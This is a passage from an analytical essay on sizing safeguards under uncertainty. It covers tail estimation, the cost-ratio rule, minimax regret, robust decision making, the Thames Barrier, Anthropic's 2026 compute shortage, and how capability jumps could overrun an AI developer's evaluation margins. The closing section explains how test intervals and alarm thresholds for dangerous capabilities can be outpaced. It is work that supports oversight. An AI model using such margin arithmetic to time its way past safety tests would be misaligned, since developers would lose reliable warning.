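Jonathan and colleagues found the same order in simulations with values of ξ between −0.4 and 0.1, typical of storm waves. With samples of 100 surges, averaging the parameters gave levels that were too low. The averaged annual chance gave levels that were too high, by about 20% when ξ was near −0.1. Averaging the levels gave errors of 5% or less for most values of ξ, and they judge it probably the best method overall. However, with samples of 100, the averaged annual chance brought the true chance of exceedance closest to the intended one.

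The cost-ratio rule should use the averaged annual chance, because the expected cost of a shortage depends on its probability averaged over all the tails the planner considers possible. Someone who used ξ = 0.25 and built to 650 would accept an average chance of about 1 in 43 a year while believing it was 1 in 100. Avoiding this means building a safeguard that will often turn out larger than it needed to be. Jonathan and colleagues would prefer engineers to carry the whole distribution through to the probability of failure rather than reduce it to a design level partway through.

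### Infinite expected losses

The average size of a surge is infinite if ξ is 1 or more, as it is in both estimates for epidemics. The average can also be infinite when the best estimate of ξ is well below 1. The twelve surges gave an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.35, which leaves about a 1% chance that ξ exceeds 1 if the errors follow a bell curve. That chance is enough to make the average over all possible values of ξ infinite.

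The cost-ratio rule still gives an answer in this case. Every size has an infinite expected cost, but the difference between one size and the next is finite, and the rule uses only that difference. The planner can no longer compare the total expected loss with a budget or with the expected loss from another danger.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate policy faces this problem. Scientists have limited evidence about how much the planet will warm, so they do not know how widely the possible outcomes spread. Averaging over the possible spreads turns even a bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail. In the usual economic models, the value of an extra unit of consumption also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these imply that society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption after a catastrophe. Weitzman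 took this as a sign that cost-benefit results depend heavily on how the analyst treats the worst outcomes, not as a literal recommendation.

The economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck replied that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Nordhaus pointed out that people accept small risks of death for modest sums, which suggests that they put a finite value on avoiding even the worst outcome. The argument that produces the infinity would also justify unlimited spending on every danger with a small chance of ending civilisation, and society cannot pay for them all. Pindyck argued that if the value of extra consumption has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending on prevention as a heavy-tailed one.

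These replies make the expected loss finite, but the planner still has to choose the largest possible loss, and that limit strongly affects the result. For a tail with ξ = 1.62, raising the limit tenfold multiplies the expected loss by about 2.4. Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as their limit. Van Dantzig had set a similar limit in 1956, with a loss curve that levels off at the point where the country can no longer exist, though he could not say where that point was.

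### Computing demand in 2026

Buying too much computing capacity for AI can be as ruinous as buying too little. Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two before it needs them. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why it did not buy more. Revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year. Two more such years would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. The same would happen if growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold. Anthropic had therefore bought an amount that covered strong growth but "won't capture the full 10x a year".

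Amodei also gave some simplified figures for the industry, in which $50 billion of computing supports $150 billion of revenue. A dollar of idle computing then costs $1, and a missing dollar of computing costs $3 of revenue minus the $1 saved, or $2. The cost-ratio rule gives 1/(1 + 2), so a company with these costs should expect to run short one year in three. (The dike in van Dantzig's example should fail one year in 30,000.)

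Other considerations can raise or lower the ratio. If idle computing can do research worth half its price, the spare cost falls to $0.50 and the company should run short only one year in five. If overbuying could destroy the company, so that each idle dollar does $4 of harm, it should run short two years in three. Companies with large profits elsewhere are less likely to go bankrupt. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion.

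Three months later, Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year "and yet we saw 80x", according to VentureBeat. The 80x was an annualised rate for the first quarter, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, omits this. At that rate, demand grows by a factor of 80^(1/4), or 3.0, in one quarter. Tenfold annual growth gives a factor of 1.8, so demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. If Anthropic had bought only enough for fivefold growth, which is possible given the February interview, demand was about twice what it had bought for.

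The monthly figures are roughly consistent with revenue tripling in a quarter. VentureBeat reports annualised revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. Growth to the March figure would be 20-fold at an annual rate, and growth to the April figure over 120-fold. Annualising raises the quarter's growth to the fourth power, which magnifies any error in the dates.

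A better forecast would probably not have led Anthropic to buy enough. Suppose a planner in 2025 expected tenfold growth, with a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of three. That forecast gives growth of 80-fold or more a 3% chance. A planner who accepts a shortage one year in three would buy enough for 16-fold growth, and one who accepts a shortage two years in three would buy enough for sixfold growth. Either planner would have accepted the risk of a shortage like the one in 2026.

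In Amodei's simplified example, a company uses half its computing to serve customers and half for research. If demand reached 1.7 times the plan, serving customers would take about 84% of the total, leaving 16% for research. Research computing is therefore a reserve that a company can use immediately, though doing so takes computing away from its next model.

Anthropic also rationed customers' use. Its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled usage limits from 13 to 28 March outside the busiest weekday hours, 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. on the US east coast, which gave people a reason to work at other times. By April it was metering use more tightly in those hours, and frequent outages had driven some business customers to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. Other companies were also short of computing capacity. OpenAI dropped its Sora video model, partly to free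 up capacity, and set new daily limits for some subscribers, while Google had restricted free access to Gemini 3 the previous November. Some of the complaints about Claude had another cause. Anthropic admitted that three software bugs had degraded its coding tool from early March.

Rationing also distorts the data for the next forecast, because a company that caps usage records the cap instead of the demand above it. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* tested this on simulated log-normal data. When 20% of the values hit the cap and the analyst ignored the cap, the estimated mean of the logarithms was 18% too low and their spread 24% too low. In that example, the estimated level that one value in a thousand exceeds falls from about 750 to 180. The analyst can avoid most of the error by entering each capped value as "at least" the cap, as with censored attack sizes.

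In May, Anthropic eased its shortage of computing power by renting another company's spare capacity. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would rent the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 300 megawatts available within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool and ended the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers. VentureBeat explains that xAI had built the centre for its chatbot, Grok, whose users never grew to fill it. Anthropic's larger deals would have come too late, since Amazon was to supply nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026 and capacity from Google and Broadcom would start arriving in 2027.

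The SpaceX contract also reduced the cost of buying too much capacity. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If demand disappeared, Anthropic would owe about $3.75 billion instead of up to $45 billion. With Amodei's figures, a buyer who can cancel after a quarter wastes only about $0.25 of each dollar of unneeded yearly capacity, so the acceptable chance of a shortage falls from one in three to one in nine. An exit clause has some of the benefits of building in stages, but it also lets the supplier cancel.

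By autumn, overbuilding was the greater danger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that Anthropic's commitments to suppliers were fixed while its customers could leave at any time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the first year without any revenue, and that its growth had slowed in the third quarter. A buyer who had treated the first quarter's 80-fold rate as the new trend would have prepared for annualised revenue of $720 billion by the end of 2026.

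## Planning without a trusted probability

Every method for turning an estimate into a safeguard size needs a probability, even if it is only an average over several possible tails, and that average depends on the weights. For the service with twelve surges, equal weights on ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.5 gave a 100-year level of about 1,000, while weights of 90% and 10% give about 470. Twelve surges are too few to tell which weights are right.

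*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the experts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) contrasts the chance of a car crash, which people can estimate from ample data, with forecasts of land use decades ahead, which nobody can verify in time.

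When models disagree, the planner should still work out the design level under each defensible model and see whether the decision changes. If capacity comes in blocks of 500 and the models give 1,050, 1,200 and 1,400, every model requires three blocks. Van Dantzig's dike height likewise depended only slightly on his doubtful estimate of the loss. But the 100-year level for the twelve surges ranges from about 200 to 6,000, and no single purchase suits both ends of that range.

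The alternatives also take time and money. Marchau and colleagues think these methods are worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, there are many options, and the system is too complex for experts to link options to outcomes by intuition.

Some people reject planning without probabilities. A Bayesian would assign subjective probabilities and plan with those, and someone who thinks likely futures should count for more than unlikely ones may regard any rule that ignores probabilities as worse. Some climate researchers warn that if experts refuse to give probabilities, less informed people will supply their own. Knotters, Bokhove and colleagues, in *How to cope with uncertainty monsters in flood risk management?*, recommend quantifying uncertainty wherever possible and using other approaches where it isn't.

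### Safety factors and stress scenarios

The simplest method is a safety factor. The planner multiplies a reference load by an agreed number and builds to the result. One option in a Dutch river study, for example, was to build dikes for 1.5 times the second-highest flow ever measured.

A safety factor requires no model of the tail, but how much protection it gives depends on the tail. As with the margins over a past record, a factor of 1.5 that is ample for a thin tail is almost useless for epidemics. (The safety buffers in AI developers' policies raise the same difficulty.)

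In a stress scenario, the planner describes one severe surge in detail and checks whether the safeguard would cope. The result is a pass or a fail, with a list of anything that broke. Marchau and colleagues note that scenarios tend to stay close to business as usual and rarely include abrupt changes, so a safeguard can pass every test and still be too small.

The planner can also start from a failure and work back to the conditions that would cause it. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a simplified example based on the reservoirs that supply Boston. The modellers defined failure as a less than 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any year, then found the combinations of temperature and rainfall that would cause it. Climate scientists then only have to judge whether the future will be "too dry" or "wet enough", which is easier than forecasting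 the whole climate. But "too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a disaster, and the dividing line holds only for the plan the modellers tested.

### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret compares several sizes across several surges. For each surge, the planner finds the cheapest size and calculates every other size's regret, which is how much more it would have cost. The planner then chooses the size whose largest regret is smallest.

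Suppose capacity costs 1 per unit and each missing unit costs 4. A planner who builds 3 and meets a surge of 10 pays 3 for capacity and 28 for the shortfall, a total of 31. Building 10 would have cost 10, so the regret is 21.

| Size | Surge of 1 | Surge of 3 | Surge of 10 | Surge of 30 | Largest regret, surges up to 10 | Largest regret, surges up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 87 | 27 | 87 |
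| 3 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 81 | 21 | 81 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 60 | 9 | 60 |
| 30 | 29 | 27 | 20 | 0 | not offered | 29 |

If the list of surges and sizes stops at 10, the rule picks 10. Adding 30 to the list changes the choice to 30, even though nobody has learned anything about how likely a surge of 30 is.

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved that this happens generally. As long as the cost curves are convex, which roughly means that each further step away from the best size costs at least as much as the last, two extreme scenarios determine the answer. With these costs, if the planner can build any size and the surges run from L to H, the rule gives

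(L + 3H)/4.

The result is 7.75 for surges from 1 to 10 and 22.75 for surges from 1 to 30. Adding scenarios within either range would not change these figures.

Planners use the rule for large decisions. Britain was using it to decide how much electricity capacity to buy several years ahead when *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) was written. According to that paper, part of the rule's appeal is that it focuses on the worst outcome but gives weight only to scenarios in which the choice makes a real difference. If planners instead choose the size with the lowest worst-case cost, a scenario that is expensive whatever they build can determine the choice. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds that such worst-case choices are often too conservative.

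The choice of size still implies a probability, even if no one states it. The size of 7.75 is exactly what the cost-ratio rule would give if every surge between 1 and 10 were equally likely. Going from 10 to 30 costs 20 and saves 80 if the surge of 30 comes, so on average it is worthwhile only if the chance of that surge is above 1 in 4. A planner who builds 30 because of the regret table is acting as if the chance were that high.

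This calculation is also a reply to the objection. People who disagree about whether the chance of a surge of 30 is 1% or 5% can still agree that it is below 25%, which is all they need to settle on 10. For decisions in general, Kalra and colleagues recommend first testing the options under many assumptions, then seeking agreement on the decision instead of on the assumptions.

Zachary points out another flaw, that the choice between two plans can depend on a third that nobody wants. Break-even probabilities do not repair this. Suppose plan A costs 10 in a calm year and 20 in a bad one, and plan B costs 17 and 15. The largest regrets are 5 for A and 7 for B, so the rule picks A. Now add plan C, which costs 40 in a calm year and 5 in a bad one. The largest regrets become 15 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C, so the rule switches to B. Someone who wanted B could therefore get it by adding C to the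 list.

### How large an error a plan can stand

Info-gap analysis measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops being acceptable. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) lists its three components as a model, a performance requirement and a model of the uncertainty. For the uncertainty model, the analyst usually starts with a range around the best estimate and widens it step by step.

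This example uses the costs from the regret table, a best estimate of 6 for the surge, and a requirement that the total cost be at most 20.

| Size | Largest surge that meets the requirement | Error in the estimate that the plan can stand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.25 | 21% |
| 6 | 9.5 | 58% |
| 10 | 12.5 | 108% |

The output is a trade-off in which a stricter requirement leaves less room for error. If the total cost may not exceed 10, a safeguard of size 10 can tolerate an error of up to 67% in the estimate and one of size 6 only 17%, while one of size 3 exceeds the limit even if the estimate is right.

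One objection is that the analysis starts from an estimate nobody trusts. Tolerating a 108% error does not help against a surge of 30. The starting estimate can also change which plan looks best. Suppose a small safeguard is acceptable for loads from 2 to 9 and a large leasing contract for loads from 5 to 20. The contract does not pay for itself below 5. If the estimate is 6, the small safeguard can tolerate an error of 3 in either direction, but the contract can tolerate an error of only 1. If the estimate is 10, the small safeguard is already unacceptable, and the contract can tolerate an error of 5.

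The planner can repeat the analysis from several starting estimates, and the objection matters little if the same plan comes out best each time. Earlier comparisons give the method some support. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) reports that two studies found similar but not identical results from info-gap analysis and robust decision making. Other studies found that info-gap analysis led to substantially different plans from robust optimisation, which searches by computer for plans that do well across many futures.

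### Robust decision making and adaptive pathways

Robust decision making, a four-step method developed by RAND Corporation researchers, replaces the short list of surges with thousands of simulated futures.

1. List the uncertainties, the options and the outcomes that matter.
2. Run a model of each candidate plan through a large number of futures.
3. Search for the combinations of conditions under which the plan fails. Analysts call this scenario discovery.
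4. Compare the plans' costs and benefits, revise the weak ones and repeat until one is good enough.

In adaptive pathways planning, planners expect that any one measure will eventually stop being enough. They identify the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet the objective, called its tipping point, and estimate when each scenario would reach those conditions. They then arrange the measures into sequences, map these as alternative routes, choose one, and set the triggers for moving to the next measure.

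Kwakkel and colleagues applied both methods to an imaginary stretch of river modelled on the Dutch Waal. They simulated century-long futures that varied in climate, land use, dike strength, flood damage and the effect of cooperation with places upstream.

The robust decision making analysis began with a case in which no action was taken. Flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of 5,000 futures. Severe climate change and growing cities occurred together in 91% of those 972 futures, and damage exceeded €50 billion in 90% of all futures with that combination. The analysis then tested five measures and improved the most promising. One of the two best final plans raised the dikes to withstand a 1-in-500-year river flow and moved to a 1-in-1,000-year standard only if severe climate change became apparent. It reduced costs, damage and deaths compared with the earlier plans.

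The signal for the higher standard was the number of days a year with very low flow, averaged over thirty years, which earlier work on the Rhine had found to be one of the best indicators of climate change. This suits a problem with few extreme episodes because low flows are frequent enough to count, while disastrous floods are too rare to reveal a change in risk quickly. If the annual chance of a disastrous flood rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing none in the next five years.

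A computer search tested 1,000 pathways, or sequences of measures, in 200 futures each and found eleven that offered the best trade-offs. Widening the river by a small or medium amount was enough for only a few years. Raising the dikes to the 1-in-500-year level plus half a metre was enough for 50 to 75 years, after which the planners could raise them again or build floating houses.

| | Robust decision making | Adaptive pathways |
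|---|---|---|
| Runs of the river model | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Plans examined | 14 | 1,000 |
| Result | one adaptive plan | eleven pathways |
| Trigger | a long-term change in low flows | a flood of a set severity in the previous five years |

Raising the dikes to the 1-in-1,000-year standard was the only measure that appeared in both sets of solutions. Yet when Kwakkel and colleagues scored all the solutions by the same criteria, none of the eleven pathways beat the robust plan on every criterion. They concluded that the methods complement each other. Robust decision making showed why plans failed, and therefore what to monitor. The pathway search covered far more options, but the analysts had to specify the possible triggers in advance.

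The comparison covers plans for an imaginary river, so it cannot show which method would have served a real region better. Both methods also still rely on hidden probabilities. The share of bad futures, 972 out of 5,000, depends on how many futures the analysts gave a severe climate, so it should not be read as a 19% risk. The pathway search is more exposed to this problem because it ranked sequences by their average results over 200 futures, which in effect treats those futures as equally likely.

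The same approach can be used when whole models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied robust decision making across rival models of the climate and the economy without assigning them probabilities. As its title indicates, accounting for the differences between models favoured faster cuts in emissions.

### The Thames Estuary

London has followed an adaptive plan, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. The Environment Agency, which oversees flood defences in England, calls it the first strategy of its kind. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* reports that rising seas threaten 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property on the estuary. The defences include more than 330 km of walls and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close against surges from the North Sea. The agency checks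 a set of indicators every five years, revises the plan every ten, and has kept open all the options for eventually replacing the barrier.

The first full revision, in 2023, moved several dates. The table draws on the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
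| Decide on the barrier's future by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Planning time for upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

Part of the reason was faster sea level rise. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) put the average rise at 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018, compared with 1.43 mm over the whole period from 1911. The UK government said the estuary was still on the right pathway but had to reach some milestones sooner. The monitoring therefore worked as intended, since the dates changed but the plan stayed in place.

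However, the barrier is wearing out faster than expected. In its *West London Communities Information Page* (2023), the Environment Agency warned that if the barrier kept closing so often, it could not do its original job as reliably as required. Insurance Business' *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* reports more than 221 closures since 1982, including 50 in 2013–14, and that officials expect 50 every year by 2035. Outside the 2013–14 season, the barrier has closed about four times a year on average.

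In August 2026, IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* reported that officials now expected to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* had set the decision for 2040 and completion for 2070, thirty years later. If the decision date stays the same, there will be ten to twenty years between the decision and the completion of a project that would cost at least £20 billion.

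### When the trigger comes too late

A trigger is useful only if the safeguard can grow before the load outgrows it. Suppose the load multiplies by g every year, and it takes T years to notice the change, decide and build. To have the larger safeguard ready in time, the planner must start when the load reaches

capacity / g^T.

At 3.6 mm a year, the sea at the Thames rises about 5 cm during a fifteen-year project, so a modest margin covers the delay unless the rise accelerates sharply. If demand for computing grows tenfold a year and a new data centre takes a year to deliver, the planner has to order more when load is only 10% of capacity. If delivery takes two years, the planner has to order at 1%, which means relying on a forecast rather than a trigger.

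The formula is no use for a single surge. No company can add capacity during a DDoS attack that lasts 35 seconds, and even a wave that lasts for months can be well under way before officials notice it. Triggers can track gradual changes in the size or frequency of surges, but only existing capacity can meet a surge when it comes.

Planners can shorten the delay by buying land, obtaining permits, signing standby contracts, or building foundations strong enough for a higher wall in advance. If preparation cuts the wait for new computing from a year to three months, the trigger in the example rises from 10% of capacity to 56%. Planners pay for the preparation even if they never build the enlargement, but the preparation costs much less.

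Waiting has other risks. Kalra and colleagues note that a dike encourages people to settle behind it, which increases the damage if the sea rises more than expected and nobody raises the dike. A trigger also does not oblige anyone to pay for the work. The Thames plan would cost an estimated £16 billion, and IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* reported that it was not fully funded.

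### Gradual failure and shared capacity

The choice of size matters less if a surge that exceeds it does less harm. In the regret table, a missing unit costs 4. If the planner can cut that cost to 2, the largest regret for size 10 falls from 60 to 20, while for size 30 it stays at 29. The rule then picks size 10, even though the surge of 30 is still on the list.

Kwakkel and colleagues included several measures of this kind. Covering dikes in asphalt instead of grass makes a sudden breach less likely when water washes over them. Side channels take water only once the flow passes a threshold. Floating houses cut damage to a tenth. Similarly, an online service can slow down or drop its least important requests before the whole system stops, and a response team can decide beforehand which cases to postpone.

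Renting changes the table in the same way. If the planner can rent capacity during a surge for 2 per unit, a shortfall costs 2 instead of 4. Borrowing capacity from another use, such as an AI company's research computing, also works. But renting works only if somebody else has spare capacity at the right moment. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX depended on a data centre that happened to be underused while other AI companies were short of computing.

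Sharing spreads the cost of a reserve over several owners. Suppose each of ten companies has a 5% chance of needing 20 extra units during the peak season. Separate reserves would total 200 units. If the companies' needs are independent, a shared reserve of 40 units would cover two companies at once and fall short in only about 1% of seasons. Each company would pay for 4 units instead of 20. Upstream cooperation played a similar role in the Waal study by limiting the peak flow that reached the area, though Kwakkel and colleagues treated its effect as very uncertain.

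The calculation fails if the surges arrive together. If a botnet or faulty software update hits all ten companies at once, the shared reserve covers only two of them. Before joining a pool, a company should work out which surges could hit every member at once and keep its own reserve for those.

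## Preparing for jumps in AI capability

An AI developer's safeguards, such as tests for dangerous abilities and monitoring of what its models do, are adequate for models up to some level of ability. The gap between that level and the level of its current model is the developer's reserve. Steady progress uses up this reserve at a fairly predictable rate, but a capability jump can use up much of it in one release.

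### How large is a jump?

A jump is progress beyond the trend, and the usual unit is time. If a new model scores y, the trend predicted ŷ for its release date, and scores normally rise by r a month, the jump is

(y − ŷ)/r

months of normal progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. On the company's own combined score, the model was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, so it came about five months early. The figure depends on the calendar as well as the model. If Anthropic had waited another month, the jump would have been a month smaller.

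The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the best yearly scores on a test were 50%, 60% and 70%, and this year's is 90%.

| Scale | Normal yearly gain | This year's gain | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct, p | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12 months |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.42 | 1.35 | 26 months |
| Reduction in errors, −ln(1 − p) | 0.26 | 1.10 | 40 months |

All three scales put the scores in the same order, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer one.

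Gregory Lewis argued in 2026 that every existing measure of AI capability has this problem. On a thermometer, one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. No AI scale has equal intervals in that sense. The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model of capability C scores

σ(α(C − D))

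on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones and σ is an S-shaped curve. With α = 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those intervals come from the curve, which Epoch chose by convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit the results just as well. IQ scores have the same weakness.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete scale called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional needs for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Each additional hour is the same length, but ability may not be proportional to hours. If it were, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

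This criticism does not undermine the order of the models. A higher score is still evidence of a better model, and replacing the S-shaped curve barely changes the long-run picture. But replacing the curve does change the gaps between neighbouring models, and a jump is one of those gaps. A planner can therefore ask questions that need only an order, such as whether a model can do a specific thing that would defeat a safeguard, or how long other developers take to match a model. If they take eight months, the lead is eight months on every scale that ranks the models the same way.

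### Jumps in other technologies

AI has a short history, so researchers have looked for jumps elsewhere. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends in areas from bridge spans to explosives. It measured each jump in years. For example, if a trend had been rising by two units a year, and a new record came five years after the last one and 200 units above it, the trend had made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

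| | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Events behind all jumps of at least 10 years | 63 |
| Events behind jumps that were both large (100 years) and robust | 10 |

A jump counted as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke with it. Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable jumped about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in message speed.

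In the trends AI Impacts studied, an average of 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If that rate applied to AI, the chance of at least one in the next twenty data points would be 25% (1 − 0.986^20). This is best read as a loose upper bound, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Some of the jumps may also come from gaps in early records. For example, two eighteenth-century cotton gins look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts suspects that it does not know enough about earlier machines. The rate could also be too low in one respect, because the researchers studied some trends for only a limited period and could have missed jumps outside it.

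The choice of trend matters as much as the scale. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially.

Another difficulty with this reference class is that its jumps are far larger than those AI developers have faced. On Anthropic's trend, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 136 points, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ by 26 points on Epoch's index. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, had no ten-year jumps, though they could have had several five-month ones.

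The study is more useful in showing that a jump can start a faster trend. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Air speed records also climbed much faster after a jump in 1956. A planner who treats every jump as a one-off may therefore leave too little margin for the models that follow.

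### Mythos Preview and the pace since

The first well-documented change of pace in AI was gradual. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The best model that month, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025. That is a gain of about 17 points a year, which implies about 9 points a year before the change. Epoch also found that METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. It links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

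Single jumps are harder to detect. Epoch's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about five months of progress. Uncertainty about one model's score can therefore be as large as the Mythos Preview jump.

Anthropic computes its own version of the index, with internal benchmarks added, so its scores do not match Epoch's. When it announced Mythos Preview, it estimated how much its progress had sped up, and the estimate depended on where it placed the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis written soon after the announcement, gives the results for two break points. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The 67.4 figure rests almost entirely on one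 new model. As with the forecasts of DDoS attacks, moving the break by a few months more than doubled the estimate.

The outside analysis converted the speed-up into a time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and horizons had been doubling about every three months. At 4.28 times the normal pace, the two months to April amounted to 8.6 months of normal progress, or almost three doublings, which gives a horizon of 87 hours. The table applies the same method to other speed-ups.

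| Assumed pace | Doublings in two months | Forecast time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | 19 hours |
| 1.86 times normal | 1.2 | 28 hours |
| About 3 times, from the 8 points visible on Anthropic's chart | 2.0 | 49 hours |
| 4.28 times | 2.9 | 87 hours |

METR's measurements of earlier models support the first row. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that these models' time horizons grew about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would reach about 18 hours in two months. The evidence for a longer horizon was thin. Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours, but that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

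The analysis also includes a scenario in which the jump starts a new trend and horizons double every month from then on. By the end of 2026, AI systems would complete tasks that take a person more than five years, compared with about 96 hours if horizons grew from 19 hours at the normal pace. According to the analysis, the faster scenario is unlikely and Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only weak evidence for that view. It was just 1.0 point above the old trend, less than a month's progress, but it scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not move the frontier and could not show much about the frontier's speed.

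Better evidence came in November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is close to Anthropic's lower one from April, and the interval excludes 4.28. Growth stayed faster than before, but not as fast as the single jump had implied.

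The interval allows for only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent ordinary work. Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

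The pace had not slowed by the end of the year. Charts that Anthropic published on 4 December include three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model then on sale.

Whether the pace continues depends partly on its cause. Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview gains to human research and withheld the details, so the advance could have been a one-off. By autumn METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If better models speed up the work on their successors, one jump is more likely to lead to another.

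### Sizing the margin

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy set its test intervals and safety margins in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. A model trained with a method that is twice as efficient counts as having used twice the computation.

Suppose a developer tests its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and sets the alarm six times below the level it considers dangerous. In the worst case, a model tests just below the alarm and then grows fourfold before the next test, which leaves it 1.5 times below the danger level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that margin equals about two months of growth. A five-month jump on top of the fourfold growth, equivalent to a factor of 2.7, would take the model past the danger level.

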